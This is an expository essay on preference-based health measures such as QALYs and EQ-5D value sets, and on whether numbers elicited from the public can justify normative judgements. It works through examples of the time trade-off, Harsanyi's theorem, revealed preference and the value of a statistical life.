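# Preference-Based Measures as Proxies for Values: Can Numbers Elicited from the Public Ground Normative Judgements?

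## What is a preference-based measure, and how is one made?

A preference-based measure is a scale whose numbers come from people's preferences between the things it scores. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, all things considered, for whatever reason. Researchers ask a sample of the public to compare states of health, levels of risk, policies, or ways out of a moral dilemma, then turn the answers into numbers and pass them to decision-makers. Health economists have developed the method furthest, because health services constantly have to choose between benefits that share no natural unit.

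Suppose a health service can afford only one of two drugs. One would free people with a chronic condition from pain but not lengthen their lives. The other would give people with a different illness two more years of life but not relieve their symptoms. Doctors can measure pain relief on a pain scale and survival in years, but no medical fact determines how many points on the pain scale equal a year of life. Zameska (2019) similarly argues in *Valuing Health*, a master's thesis in philosophy, that nobody can say whether a person with a broken wrist is healthier than one with a broken ankle without some view of what working wrists and ankles are worth.

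The most common solution is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2019), in *Future Directions in Valuing Benefits for Estimating QALYs*, give the formula:

QALYs = years of life × weight for the state of health

The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, so two years at 0.5 count the same as one year in full health. A weight below 0 means that people regard the state as worse than being dead. Health economists usually call the weight a "utility", but that term is accurate only under conditions that many survey numbers don't meet. "Value weight" is a more neutral term for how much an outcome counts in a decision, because it doesn't assume anything about why the outcome counts.

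### Describing a state of health

Brazier (2005), in *Current state of the art in preference-based measures of health*, divides a preference-based measure into two parts, a standard system for describing health states and a set of weights that gives each state a single score. The most popular descriptive system is the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire from the international EuroQol Group. Brazier and colleagues cite a review of articles from 2004 to 2010 in which 63.2% of the studies that used a generic preference-based measure used the EQ-5D.

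Patients who fill in the EQ-5D rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. The answers form one of 3,125 five-digit profiles. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst state.

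A profile describes a person's health without valuing it. Adding up its digits would treat all profiles with the same total as equally bad, whether the main problem was getting washed and dressed or severe pain. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, point out that 381 different profiles add up to 15. Preference weights are meant to replace the assumption that such profiles are equally bad with evidence of how much people mind each problem.

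### Asking people to choose

Most of the tasks that produce such evidence make people give something up, which in the standard gamble is safety. A woman imagines living in severe pain for ten years. The interviewer offers her a treatment that will either restore her to full health for those ten years or kill her at once, and varies the risk of death until she finds the two options equally good. *Health and happiness research topics*, an essay series on measuring health and well-being, gives the example of a 20% risk, which makes the weight for severe pain 0.8. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so a treatment with an 80% chance of full health is worth 0.8 on average, and she has judged the certain pain equal to it.

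In the time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to be in full health. If a man finds 8 years in full health exactly as good as 10 years with moderate pain and moderate depression, the weight for that state is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state, and this simple task can't measure how bad they think the state is. EuroQol's interviewers therefore switch to comparing a life of ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter life in full health. Someone who finds five healthy years exactly as good as the longer life would give up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. If w is the weight, then 5 = 10 + 10w, so w is −0.5.

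Giving up all ten healthy years results in a value of −1, the lowest the task allows. This minimum depends on the task's design. *Health and happiness research topics* describes an experiment in which the lowest values were about −1.5 when the healthy period was twice as long as the bad one, and about −4 when it was five times as long.

A discrete choice experiment is easier for respondents, who only have to say which of two described states is better. Researchers derive numbers from how the choices split across a sample. Suppose 90% of people think arthritis is better than blindness, while 70% think blindness is better than depression. Researchers assume that people judge with some random error, so a sample should split more evenly when two states are close in value. The statistical model therefore places arthritis and blindness further apart than blindness and depression. The resulting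 scale has distances but no zero, so researchers have to fix the position of "dead" by other means, such as including it among the options or adding a number of years to each description.

In a person trade-off, respondents compare benefits to other people. An interviewer might ask how many people a health service would have to cure of severe asthma to do as much good as saving 20 lives. If the answer is 100, one cure counts for a fifth of a life saved. Assuming that everyone in the example lives equally long and that the people saved live in full health, a cure adds 0.2, so life with severe asthma has a weight of 0.8.

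Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a good. Someone who would pay at most £300 a year to be rid of hay fever values the relief at that amount. Economists use such figures mainly in cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both costs and benefits in money. A rich person can afford to pay more for relief than a poor person with equally bad hay fever.

The examples above repeatedly give 0.8 only because their numbers were chosen to produce it. Real answers depend on more than how bad the illness is. A cautious person turns down the gamble at a risk that a bolder one would take, and a person who cares little about the distant future readily gives up final years in a time trade-off.

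### From interviews to a value set

A value set is the list of weights for every state that a questionnaire can describe. By 2022, researchers had produced 25 national value sets for the EQ-5D-5L (Devlin, Roudijk and Ludwig, 2022, *Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L*). Countries want their own because there is little reason to expect preferences to be the same everywhere.

The newest UK value set came from interviews with 1,200 adults between January and September 2023. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports that 1,102 of them took part by video call and 98 in person, and that the sample matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Under the study plan by Rowen and colleagues, participants received £50 and first rated their own health on the EQ-5D. They practised the time trade-off on life in a wheelchair and a few other states, then completed the ten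 trade-offs that counted. Afterwards the interviewer showed them the ranking their answers implied and asked whether they would reconsider any answers. The analysts excluded the answers that people marked for reconsideration. They also planned to drop an interviewer's data if 40% or more of that person's interviews broke the protocol, for instance by completing the ten tasks in under five minutes.

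Together, the participants valued 102 states, about 3% of the total. The team estimated the rest using regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each factor contributes to a result. In this case, the factors are the levels of each dimension, and the regression estimates how much each one lowers the value people give. Each of the five dimensions has four levels below "no problems", so there are twenty deductions, and a profile's weight is 1 minus the deductions that apply to it. The team used a random effects Tobit model, a form of regression that accounts for the fact that each person gave several answers and that nobody could answer below −1. The worst state, 55555, has an estimated value of −0.567.

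The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the older UK value set, which is for a three-level version of the questionnaire and is based on fieldwork from 1993. A person who has some problems with walking and some pain but is otherwise well has the profile 21121. Subtracting 0.081 from 1 for any departure from full health, 0.069 for the walking and 0.123 for the pain leaves a weight of 0.727. A further 0.269 is subtracted if any dimension is at its worst level. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) describes this extra deduction as an important part of the value set.

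The value 0.727 combines many people's answers into one number. This aggregation hides disagreement, and quite possibly nobody in the sample would have given that value, so it would be a mistake to read it as the British public's view of this state. The number also reflects choices that researchers made. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), an earlier study for England, drew on 996 people who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices. It used the same questionnaire as the new UK set, but its value for the worst state is −0.285, only half as far below zero. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to pay for, declined to use the English set and adopted the new UK one in August 2026.

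In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) scored the same 7,169 survey responses with both the UK and the English value sets. The population averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the UK set and 0.885 with the English one. The gap was widest among people who rated their own health as very bad, whose averages were 0.243 and 0.313. No outside standard can settle which figure is nearer the truth.

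### One calculation from start to finish

The health service can now use the value set to compare its two drugs. Suppose the patients in both groups have the profile 21121, which has a weight of 0.727. The painkiller removes the pain but not the trouble with walking, so the profile changes to 21111 and the weight rises to 0.850. Over ten years each patient gains 10 × (0.850 − 0.727) = 1.23 QALYs. If the drug costs £1,500 a year more than the present treatment, the extra cost over ten years is £15,000, or about £12,200 for each QALY gained (£15,000 ÷ 1.23).

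The life-extending drug gives each patient two more years at 0.727, or 1.454 QALYs. At an extra cost of £30,000, that is about £20,600 per QALY. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) calls this figure the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which NICE uses to help judge value for money. On these numbers, the painkiller is better value. The example ignores that real appraisals also count later years for somewhat less than earlier ones.

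If the deduction for pain is halved, from 0.123 to 0.0615, and the drugs' effects and prices stay the same, the painkiller yields only 0.615 QALYs per patient, at about £24,400 per QALY. The life-extending drug's two added years now have a weight of 0.7885, so it yields 1.577 QALYs at about £19,000 per QALY and becomes better value than the painkiller. The example is invented, but Biz and colleagues found the same effect when they recalculated past NICE appraisals with the new UK weights. Cancer drugs became better value, and treatments that improve life without extending it became worse value.

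### Stated and revealed, for oneself and for others

A value set is built from stated preferences, which people report in a survey. Economists infer revealed preferences from what people actually choose, such as the price they pay for a safer car or the extra wage they accept for a dangerous job. Either kind can be used to study willingness to pay. Weights for health states rest almost entirely on surveys, since no market lets people exchange ten impaired years for eight healthy ones. A survey answer has no direct consequences for the respondent and may be careless. A purchase is a real decision, but it depends on what the buyer knew, what the buyer could afford and what was on sale.

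It also matters whose life the question is about. Brazier notes that respondents in most studies imagine being in the health state themselves, although an interviewer could ask them to imagine it for someone else, or from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person they will turn out to be. The standard gamble and the time trade-off in their usual form therefore record what people want for themselves, while the person trade-off records what they want for others. These preferences can differ. A woman might gladly give up two of her own ten years to escape pain and still think it wrong for a health service to let some patients die sooner so that others can live without pain. Yet a value set is built from respondents' answers about their own imagined lives and then used to rank treatments for strangers.

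Part of the explanation is that health economics grew out of welfare economics, as Zameska notes, and inherited the habit of equating what people prefer with utility. That history does not justify the practice. An official who concludes that the painkiller ought to come first because the public's weights favour it relies on a bridging premise, a normative claim that leads from "people prefer this" to "this ought to be done". Which premise could support that step depends on what the number represents. It might be a prediction of how people would choose, evidence of what is good for them, a moral judgement, or a sign of what the public accepts as fair. Public bodies already use such numbers as weights in decisions about who gets treatment. So what does a figure like 0.727 mean, and what gives it authority over patients who never took part in the survey?

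## When does such a number count as a utility?

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theory in which a utility is a number that represents one person's preferences between gambles. Such a number exists only if those preferences satisfy certain conditions. The figure 0.727 comes from a statistical model of many people's answers about years of life, so it doesn't obviously qualify as a utility in this sense.

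### What the theorem requires and what it delivers

The theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a surgeon might offer a woman an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms that her preferences must satisfy.

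Completeness means that, given any two prospects, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she likes surgery at least as much as tablets, and tablets at least as much as no treatment, she likes surgery at least as much as no treatment. Independence means that if she prefers surgery to tablets, she still prefers it when both come with the same 10% chance of a cancelled appointment. Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. If she prefers full health to severe pain and severe pain to death, there must be some risk of death small enough that she would accept it for a cure, and some risk large enough that she would refuse.

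Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) point out in *Drop Dead* that some people may rank every state of life above death, for religious or other reasons. If a man refuses any risk of death, however small, to escape severe pain, his preferences violate continuity, so no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can represent them.

If the woman's preferences do satisfy the axioms, we can assign each outcome a number so that she prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. She doesn't have to calculate anything, since the numbers only summarise what she would choose.

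Any outcome can be assigned a utility of 0 and any better one a utility of 1, and her choices then determine the rest. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but a temperature rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Multiplying all her utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes none of the choices they imply, but squaring them can. Suppose death has a utility of 0, full health 1 and severe pain 0.8. She then turns down a treatment with a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death, because its expected utility is only 0.7. Squaring lowers the utility of severe pain to 0.64 but leaves the treatment at 0.7, so the treatment would wrongly appear to be the better option.

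The standard gamble applies the theorem directly. For the woman who would accept a 20% risk of death to escape ten years of severe pain, the pain and the gamble are equally good, so they must have the same expected utility:

u(pain) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The method also works for states worse than dead. Suppose she finds immediate death exactly as good as a 20% chance of full health and an 80% chance of a terrible state. Then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8u, so the state's utility, u, is −0.25. If she needed a 90% chance of full health to take the gamble, u would be −9, and the theory sets no lower limit on u.

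### What a time trade-off needs

A time trade-off contains no gamble, so the theorem alone can't turn its answers into utilities. Something has to connect years of life with utility. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y*, a study of the questionnaire's version for young people, starts from a general model:

utility of T years in state Q = L(T) × U(Q)

L(T) is the utility of living T years in full health, and U(Q) is the weight for health state Q, with full health at 1. The man equated 8 healthy years with 10 years of moderate pain and depression, so L(8) = L(10) × U(Q), and the weight for that state is L(8) ÷ L(10).

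The usual weight of 0.8 follows only if L is a straight line, so that every year adds the same utility. Suppose lifetime utility grows with the square root of years, perhaps because he cares less about the distant future. Four healthy years are then worth only twice as much as one, and the same answer to the interviewer gives a weight of √8 ÷ √10, or about 0.89. In a standard gamble, L(10) appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the weight doesn't depend on the shape of L.

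For states worse than dead, the error is in the opposite direction. The respondent who found five healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones received a weight of −0.5. If lifetime utility in full health is proportional to the square root of years lived, and the weight multiplies the utility that years eleven to twenty would add in full health, the weight is about −0.71 and the lowest value the task allows is −2.41 instead of −1.

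In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, advice commissioned by NICE, Brouwer notes that analysts commonly assume linear utility when they convert time trade-off answers, and do not correct for discounting of the future or for loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. According to Sampson and colleagues, the method's inventors introduced it in 1972 because respondents struggled with probabilities, and intended a mathematical function to link its results to standard gamble utilities. Sampson and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, nobody has ever fully stated the axioms behind the time trade-off scale.

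Replacing 0.8 with 0.89 would not fix the QALY. Ten years at 0.89 make 8.9 QALYs and eight healthy years make 8, yet the man finds them equally good. A weight of 0.8 makes the two totals match, but QALYs then misrepresent his attitude to risk. An even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death averages 5 QALYs, but to him it is only as good as 2.5 healthy years for certain, because half of √10 equals √2.5. No single weight can fit both kinds of choice unless L is a straight line.

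Schneider (2023), in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, sets out three conditions under which maximising QALYs would also maximise a person's own lifetime utility from health. First, the person's preferences about length of life and about health must be independent of each other. Second, someone who would give up two years out of ten for better health must also be willing to give up four out of twenty. Third, the person must be neutral towards risk in years of life, valuing five certain years the same as an even chance of ten years or none. Schneider regards these conditions as very restrictive, and Sampson and colleagues describe violations of the second as well documented.

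The older UK value set also departs from the theory. Its interviewers asked how much healthy time would make up for time in a very bad state, within a total of ten years. Someone who needed nine years and nine months of health to make up for three months in the state gave it a value of −39. According to Sampson and colleagues, the researchers then rescaled the negative values so that the lowest possible one was −1. A utility scale can be given a new zero or a new unit only if the change applies to the whole scale. Even if the original answers had been perfect utilities, they would no longer have been utilities after only the negative ones were shrunk.

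### Values and utilities

Decision analysts distinguish a value function, which represents preferences between outcomes that are certain, from a utility function, which represents preferences between risky prospects. The man's weight of 0.8 comes from his value function, which converts every life into the number of healthy years he finds equally good. His weight of 0.89 comes from his utility function, which in this example is the square root of his value function. The square root reflects his caution about risk. A value function may only rank outcomes. For it also to show that one improvement is twice as large as another, he has to make further judgements about the size of differences, which choices between outcomes that are certain don't always reveal.

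Health economists rarely distinguish between the terms. Schneider lists several names for the numbers in a value set, including utilities, indices, scores, preference weights and social values. He adds that "utility" is especially confusing because welfare economists use it for people's own assessment of their welfare, while health economists often use it for something else. Brooks, Boye and Slaap (2020), in *EQ-5D*, use the EuroQol Group's more modest term, "EQ-5D value", for the number attached to a health state, and acknowledge that others call it an index, a score or a utility. Brouwer prefers "relative value" because the number places a state relative to full health and dead. These terms suit the time trade-off better, although an average over a thousand people is not any one person's value function either.

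Some survey numbers don't represent the respondent's preferences about her own health. In a person trade-off, every outcome happens to someone else. Suppose a woman would give up two of her ten remaining years to be free of severe asthma, which gives asthma a weight of 0.8. She also thinks a health service should nearly always put saving lives first, so in a person trade-off she says that 1,000 asthma cures are as good as 20 lives saved. Each cure then counts as 0.02 of a life, and the weight for asthma rises to 0.98. Her view of how bad asthma is hasn't changed, but the second weight also reflects her view of what a health service owes to people in danger of dying. If her preferences between policies satisfy the axioms, she has a utility function over policies, but it doesn't measure the utility of asthma to her or to a patient.

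A rating scale has a different defect. Respondents mark a point on a line, typically from 0 to 100, without having to give anything up. A mark at 80 does not show what risk a person would take or how many years she would sacrifice, and she may not treat the distance from 80 to 90 as equal to the distance from 20 to 30. The wording of the scale can also affect the ratings. Sampson and colleagues report that ratings in the upper half of one scale became compressed when it included the phrase "half-way between being dead and completely well".

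### Does a correct utility measure well-being?

Even if a woman's 0.8 comes from a standard gamble and her preferences satisfy every axiom, the number might not measure how well her life goes. The economist John Harsanyi thought that such numbers do measure well-being, and he used this view to defend utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

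Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 assumes that each person's ranking of prospects and the moral ranking all satisfy the axioms. It also assumes ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone. "Ex ante" means that the principle applies before anyone knows how things will turn out.

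An example with two patients, Ada and Ben, shows why the values add. Under one plan, a hospital tosses a coin and cures both patients on heads and neither on tails. Under another, it cures only Ada on heads and only Ben on tails. Each patient has an even chance of a cure under either plan, so the plans are equally good for each patient and therefore equally good overall. Let the moral value of curing nobody be 0. Since the moral ranking follows expected utility, half the value of curing both must equal half the value of curing Ada plus half the value of curing Ben. The value of curing both is therefore the value of curing Ada plus the value of curing Ben.

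Some people would prefer the plan that guarantees Ada and Ben the same fate. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. The economist Amartya Sen objected instead that, even if all the assumptions are true, Harsanyi had shown only that overall good is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, not that these utilities measure well-being.

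Suppose that every healthy year adds the same amount of well-being, and that people's utility is the square root of their years only because they are cautious. Extending one person's life from 1 year to 4 raises utility from 1 to 2. Extending another's from 16 years to 25 raises it from 4 to 5. If both people's utilities have the same unit, the two gains are equal, although the first contains three years of well-being and the second contains nine. A government that maximised total utility would therefore give extra weight to people with short lives. That might be a good policy, but it isn't utilitarian, because it doesn't maximise total well-being.

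Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, bases the objection on the claim that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal: its content is only a ranking of prospects. Expected utility is one convenient way to represent that ranking. Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal well-being, in which the sizes of differences also have meaning. Weymark concedes that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse, in replying to the objection, identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he finds their reply inadequate on normative grounds.

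Harsanyi answered that if a policy-maker represents people's interests by their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities in every calculation, refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves gives him a better defence. She argues that before decision theory, people who spoke of well-being had no single scale in mind that determined whether one gain was exactly twice another. Harsanyi was therefore free to make the idea precise by using preferences under risk, and the dispute is mostly about what "welfare" means.

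Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) observe that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is right. But Greaves's defence is little help to a health authority. If "well-being" has no exact scale of its own, the authority still has to decide whether three more years for someone with one year to live should count as much as nine more for someone with sixteen. Defining well-being as von Neumann-Morgenstern utility answers this by definition, without giving a moral reason. The defence also starts from what is better for each person, while a survey records what people prefer, so survey results support the same conclusion only if people prefer what is good for them.

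### Comparing one person with another

The theorem gives Ada and Ben separate scales, each with its own zero and unit. Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by ten leaves her choices unchanged but makes her count for ten times as much when their utilities are added. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore proved at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which each person's well-being has some positive weight that the theorem doesn't determine.

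Harsanyi tried to fill the gap with preferences between whole lives. An observer can ask whether she would rather be Ada, with Ada's tastes and arthritis, or Ben, with his tastes and asthma. Harsanyi thought that all fully informed observers would give the same answer, because whatever makes people's preferences differ, such as biology or upbringing, could be included in the descriptions of the lives, leaving nothing to disagree about. Broome objected in the 1990s that this confuses the cause of a preference with its object. An observer raised strictly can read a full description of Ada's easygoing upbringing and still judge Ada's life by strict standards. Two fully informed observers may therefore disagree about who is better off, and their preferences alone can't settle which of them is right.

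By convention, health economists give everyone 0 for being dead and 1 for full health. This treats the difference between the two as equally large for everyone, including a parent of small children and a widower of ninety who feels that his life is complete. The convention has some appeal as a rule of fairness, since a year in full health counts the same whoever lives it, but nothing in either person's preferences shows that such a year means the same to both.

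*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (Jakubczyk, 2022) shows how the convention affects averages. Rachel thinks the worst health state is twice as far below full health as being dead is, so she gives the state −1. Ross thinks being dead is twice as far below full health as the worst state is, so he gives the state 0.5. Their views mirror each other, yet the average is −0.25, so the state counts as worse than dead for their two-person society. Rachel has more influence because her numbers cover a wider range.

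Schneider argues that such influence is unfair. A single parent may refuse to give up any years of life because her children need her, so her answers make ill health look trivial even though she might spend all her income on better health. Schneider would measure each person's answers on a scale from full health to their own worst state, average them, and only then put dead back on the scale.

Jakubczyk instead gives everyone the same largest possible loss, whether that is death or the worst state. Under this rule, Rachel and Ross together value the worst state at 0. In Polish data for the EQ-5D-5L, the rule raised the value of the worst state from −0.41 to −0.25, and from −0.45 to −0.11 in a model that allowed for values below the task's minimum. Schneider's method made much less difference in the older UK data, where it raised that value from −0.595 to −0.578. Both proposals replace one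 assumption about equality with another, and it is no easier to verify that people's largest losses are equal than that their losses from death are equal.

### Does zero have to mean dead?

Death has no special role in the theorem or the standard gamble. Sampson and colleagues trace the convention of scoring "dead" as zero to the researchers who introduced the time trade-off, who described the choice as arbitrary and convenient. Sampson and colleagues argue that interviewers should stop asking about "dead". In one study they cite, more than 40% of respondents hadn't realised that a ten-year time trade-off implied a shorter life than they expected. Answers also depend on attitudes to euthanasia, which have little to do with how bad a state of health is. The zero point could instead be the worst state in the questionnaire, unconsciousness or, for short illnesses, sleep.

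Defenders of the convention reply that a dead person has no years in which to gain or lose quality of life, so death must be worth zero. Sampson and colleagues agree that dead people generate no QALYs, but deny that anyone must therefore compare death with states of health. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024), in *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, develop the point by deriving the values from QALYs rather than QALYs from the values.

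Their case is convincing for treatments that only improve health, but much less so when a treatment also prolongs life. The two drugs from the earlier example show why. In the older UK set, the worst state has a weight of −0.594. Moving that state to 0 while keeping full health at 1 raises the weight of 0.727 to 0.829 and the weight of 0.850 to 0.906. The painkiller's ten-year benefit falls from 1.23 QALYs to 0.772, so each QALY costs about £19,400. If dead people still generate no QALYs, the two years added by the other drug rise from 1.454 QALYs to 1.657, so each costs about £18,100. The life-extending drug is now better value than the painkiller, although nobody's preferences have changed.

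A genuine change of the zero point would also have moved death, to 0.373. The two added years would then be worth 2 × (0.829 − 0.373) = 0.912 QALYs, and the painkiller would again be better value. A textbook objection to giving death a nonzero number is that the dead would accumulate value for ever. Schneider answers that these endless streams of value cancel out when analysts compare treatments, since everyone eventually dies.

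The zero point can be chosen freely, but the distance between death and the states of health cannot. If interviewers stop asking the public about that distance, someone else has to supply it. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* leaves it unknown for ICECAP, a family of questionnaires about what people are able to do in life, whose scale runs from the worst state to the best. Decision-makers can use such numbers to compare two improvements, but not to weigh a better life against a longer one. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* openly treats the top of the scale as a value judgement, defining 1 as full health with a standard of living that decision-makers can set to suit their purpose. A health authority could decide the position of dead just as openly, but the result would no longer come from the public's preferences.

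### Adding up numbers that are not utilities

If a number is not a utility, its average over risky outcomes may not match what patients prefer. Suppose everyone's lifetime utility is the square root of the years they live. One treatment gives each patient four healthy years for certain, and another gives an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death. The risky treatment yields 5 QALYs on average and the safe one yields 4, so a health service that maximised QALYs would choose the risky one. Every patient would choose the safe one, because its expected utility is 2 (√4), while the risky one's is about 1.6 (half of √10).

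Adding up time trade-off weights over many patients doesn't measure their total welfare either, so a larger sum doesn't show that they are better off overall. Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities applies only to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and even those need a shared unit and a reason to equate them with well-being. The argument doesn't support adding time trade-off weights.

A health service might have other reasons to maximise the total. Extra-welfarist health economists hold that a public body may pursue health instead of utility, and use public preferences only to decide what counts as more health. On this view the total is an official target, and its authority comes from whoever was entitled to set it. Schneider notes that the approach gives no guidance on who that should be or how to hold them to account.

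The numbers also have uses that don't require adding them up as welfare. The man's 0.8 records a sacrifice he said he would make, and it may be evidence of how much pain and depression damage a life. The woman who equated 1,000 asthma cures with 20 lives may have expressed a considered moral view, which is no worse for not being a utility. Even Sen accepted that von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers are important for predicting people's choices under uncertainty. A weight that fails the axioms can still predict choices if people act as their answers imply.

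## What follows from a number that only predicts choices?

On the most modest reading, a value weight summarises a regularity in people's behaviour, and it is a good one if it correctly predicts what they choose. It doesn't have to measure well-being or express a moral view. A shop can use past sales to predict how many umbrellas it will sell on a wet day without knowing why its customers dislike rain. Similarly, AI developers train reward models to predict which of two answers a person will prefer.

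On this reading, researchers could test a weight by comparing its predictions with what patients do. If the weight for a state of health is 0.8, it predicts that people in that state will accept an operation that has a 15% risk of killing them and otherwise restores full health, and refuse one with a 25% risk. The prediction would be wrong for the man who found eight healthy years as good as ten years of pain and depression if his utility is the square root of his years, because he would then refuse any such operation with a risk above about 11%.

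Few real decisions resemble a time trade-off, so health weights are rarely tested against real choices. Wages and interest rates fit the predictive interpretation better because they come from real behaviour. Governments use both to decide how much to spend on protecting people.

### What a choice reveals

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers by their purchases alone, without assuming anything about utility. His approach, now called revealed preference theory, rests on a consistency condition. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second when she can afford the first.

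Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £12 on six apples and three pears. Eight apples and two pears would also have cost £12, so her purchase reveals a preference for the basket with more pears. The next week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she spends £18 on eight apples and two pears, although last week's basket would have cost only £15. Unless her tastes have changed, it makes no sense to call either basket the one she prefers.

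Samuelson did not think any of this showed what was good for shoppers. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, cites Samuelson's warning that the theory had no bearing on welfare economics, except to show that earlier theorists had confused two separate subjects.

Later critics doubted that purchases alone reveal even preferences. In Amartya Sen's example, a guest takes an apple from a bowl if there are two, but leaves the last one for someone else. Her choices look inconsistent, though she is only being polite. An economist can make them consistent by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options, but must first know why the guest chose as she did.

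A more general problem is that every choice results from preferences and beliefs together, so an observer can infer the preference only by assuming something about the belief. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the example of Romeo, who poisons himself when he could have run away with Juliet because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. In *Preferences versus opportunities*, Fumagalli (2022) describes another requirement that critics emphasise, which is that preferences must be consistent and stable for economists to infer them reliably from choices. Decades of experiments have found that they often aren't. For instance, people may choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

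### From "people choose this" to "this ought to be done"

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers moved from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Decisions based on people's choices involve the same step, which is easier to see when the argument is written out:

1. Workers accept $900 a year in exchange for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death.
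2. Bridging premise: a government ought to value small changes in risk at the rate at which people exchange them for money.
3. Therefore, a government ought to value preventing one expected death at $9 million.

The claim about workers describes their behaviour, and without the bridging premise it implies nothing about what a government should do. Combined with a different premise, the same fact would lead to a different conclusion. For example, someone who believes that nobody should have to sell their safety could cite the $900 as a reason to ban the job.

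One defence of the bridging premise is that satisfying preferences is good in itself. Much of welfare economics takes this view and treats well-being as nothing more than getting what one prefers. But some preferences rest on false information, and some people prefer that others suffer. A more cautious defence is that people usually understand their own lives better than officials do, so their choices are evidence of what is good for them. This defence accepts that satisfying a preference isn't always good for someone. Choices can mislead, since people make mistakes about what will make their lives go well.

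Respect for choice is a separate idea because it doesn't depend on whether people choose well. Fumagalli discusses the economist Robert Sugden, who holds that having more options is good for people even if no stable preference explains what they choose. This supports letting workers make their own bargains. It gives much less support to the $9 million figure, because a government that applies the workers' rate to everyone isn't letting anyone choose. Sugden's approach also can compare two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other. It counts an optional safety feature on new cars as a gain because buyers have more to choose from, but it can't be used to judge whether the added safety of a compulsory feature makes up for losing the cheaper cars without it.

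Agreement might instead give the number its authority. If people accept, or could reasonably accept, that such figures should guide public spending, the figure is a sign of what the public regards as fair. Surveys can also ask directly what a government ought to do, and the answers may express moral judgements. A worker who takes a dangerous job, by contrast, has expressed no judgement about public policy. Treating the number as evidence of well-being, fairness or moral judgement goes beyond prediction, so someone who uses it only to predict choices can draw conclusions only about what workers choose.

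### The value of a statistical life

The $9 million in the example is what economists call the value of a statistical life. Suppose two jobs on building sites are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, and workers take it for an extra $900. Then:

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $900 ÷ 0.0001 = $9 million

If 10,000 people take the riskier job, they receive $9 million more in total each year, and on average one more of them dies. None of them has agreed to die for $9 million, because the figure only describes how people trade money for small risks. Hammitt notes in *Valuing Health Risks* that the compensation people demand for large risks may be far higher, and possibly infinite.

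An employer planning a site with an extra risk of 2 in 10,000 can use the figure to forecast that wages will have to be about $1,800 higher. Economists estimate the figure by comparing wages across many jobs and using regression to separate the effect of danger from those of skill, education and location. The forecast can be accurate even if workers are wrong about the danger. If they believe the extra risk is 1 in 30,000, they are trading money for safety at $27 million per death ($900 × 30,000), three times the official figure. An observer who sees only wages and accident records can't tell whether workers have made this mistake. But if a union then publishes the true risk, workers may demand $2,700 instead of $900, and the forecast will be wrong. Such mistakes are quite likely with numbers this small. Hammitt illustrates the difficulty by asking which is the larger chance, 5 in 100,000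 or 1 in 10,000.

A government that turns the forecast into a policy weight has to apply it to other people and other risks. Suppose a transport department could prevent five expected deaths by installing crash barriers for $60 million. The barriers are worth building if each death prevented is valued at $14 million, for a total benefit of $70 million, but not if it is valued at $9 million, for a total of $45 million. The drivers never took the job on the building site, and they may mind the danger more than the people who did.

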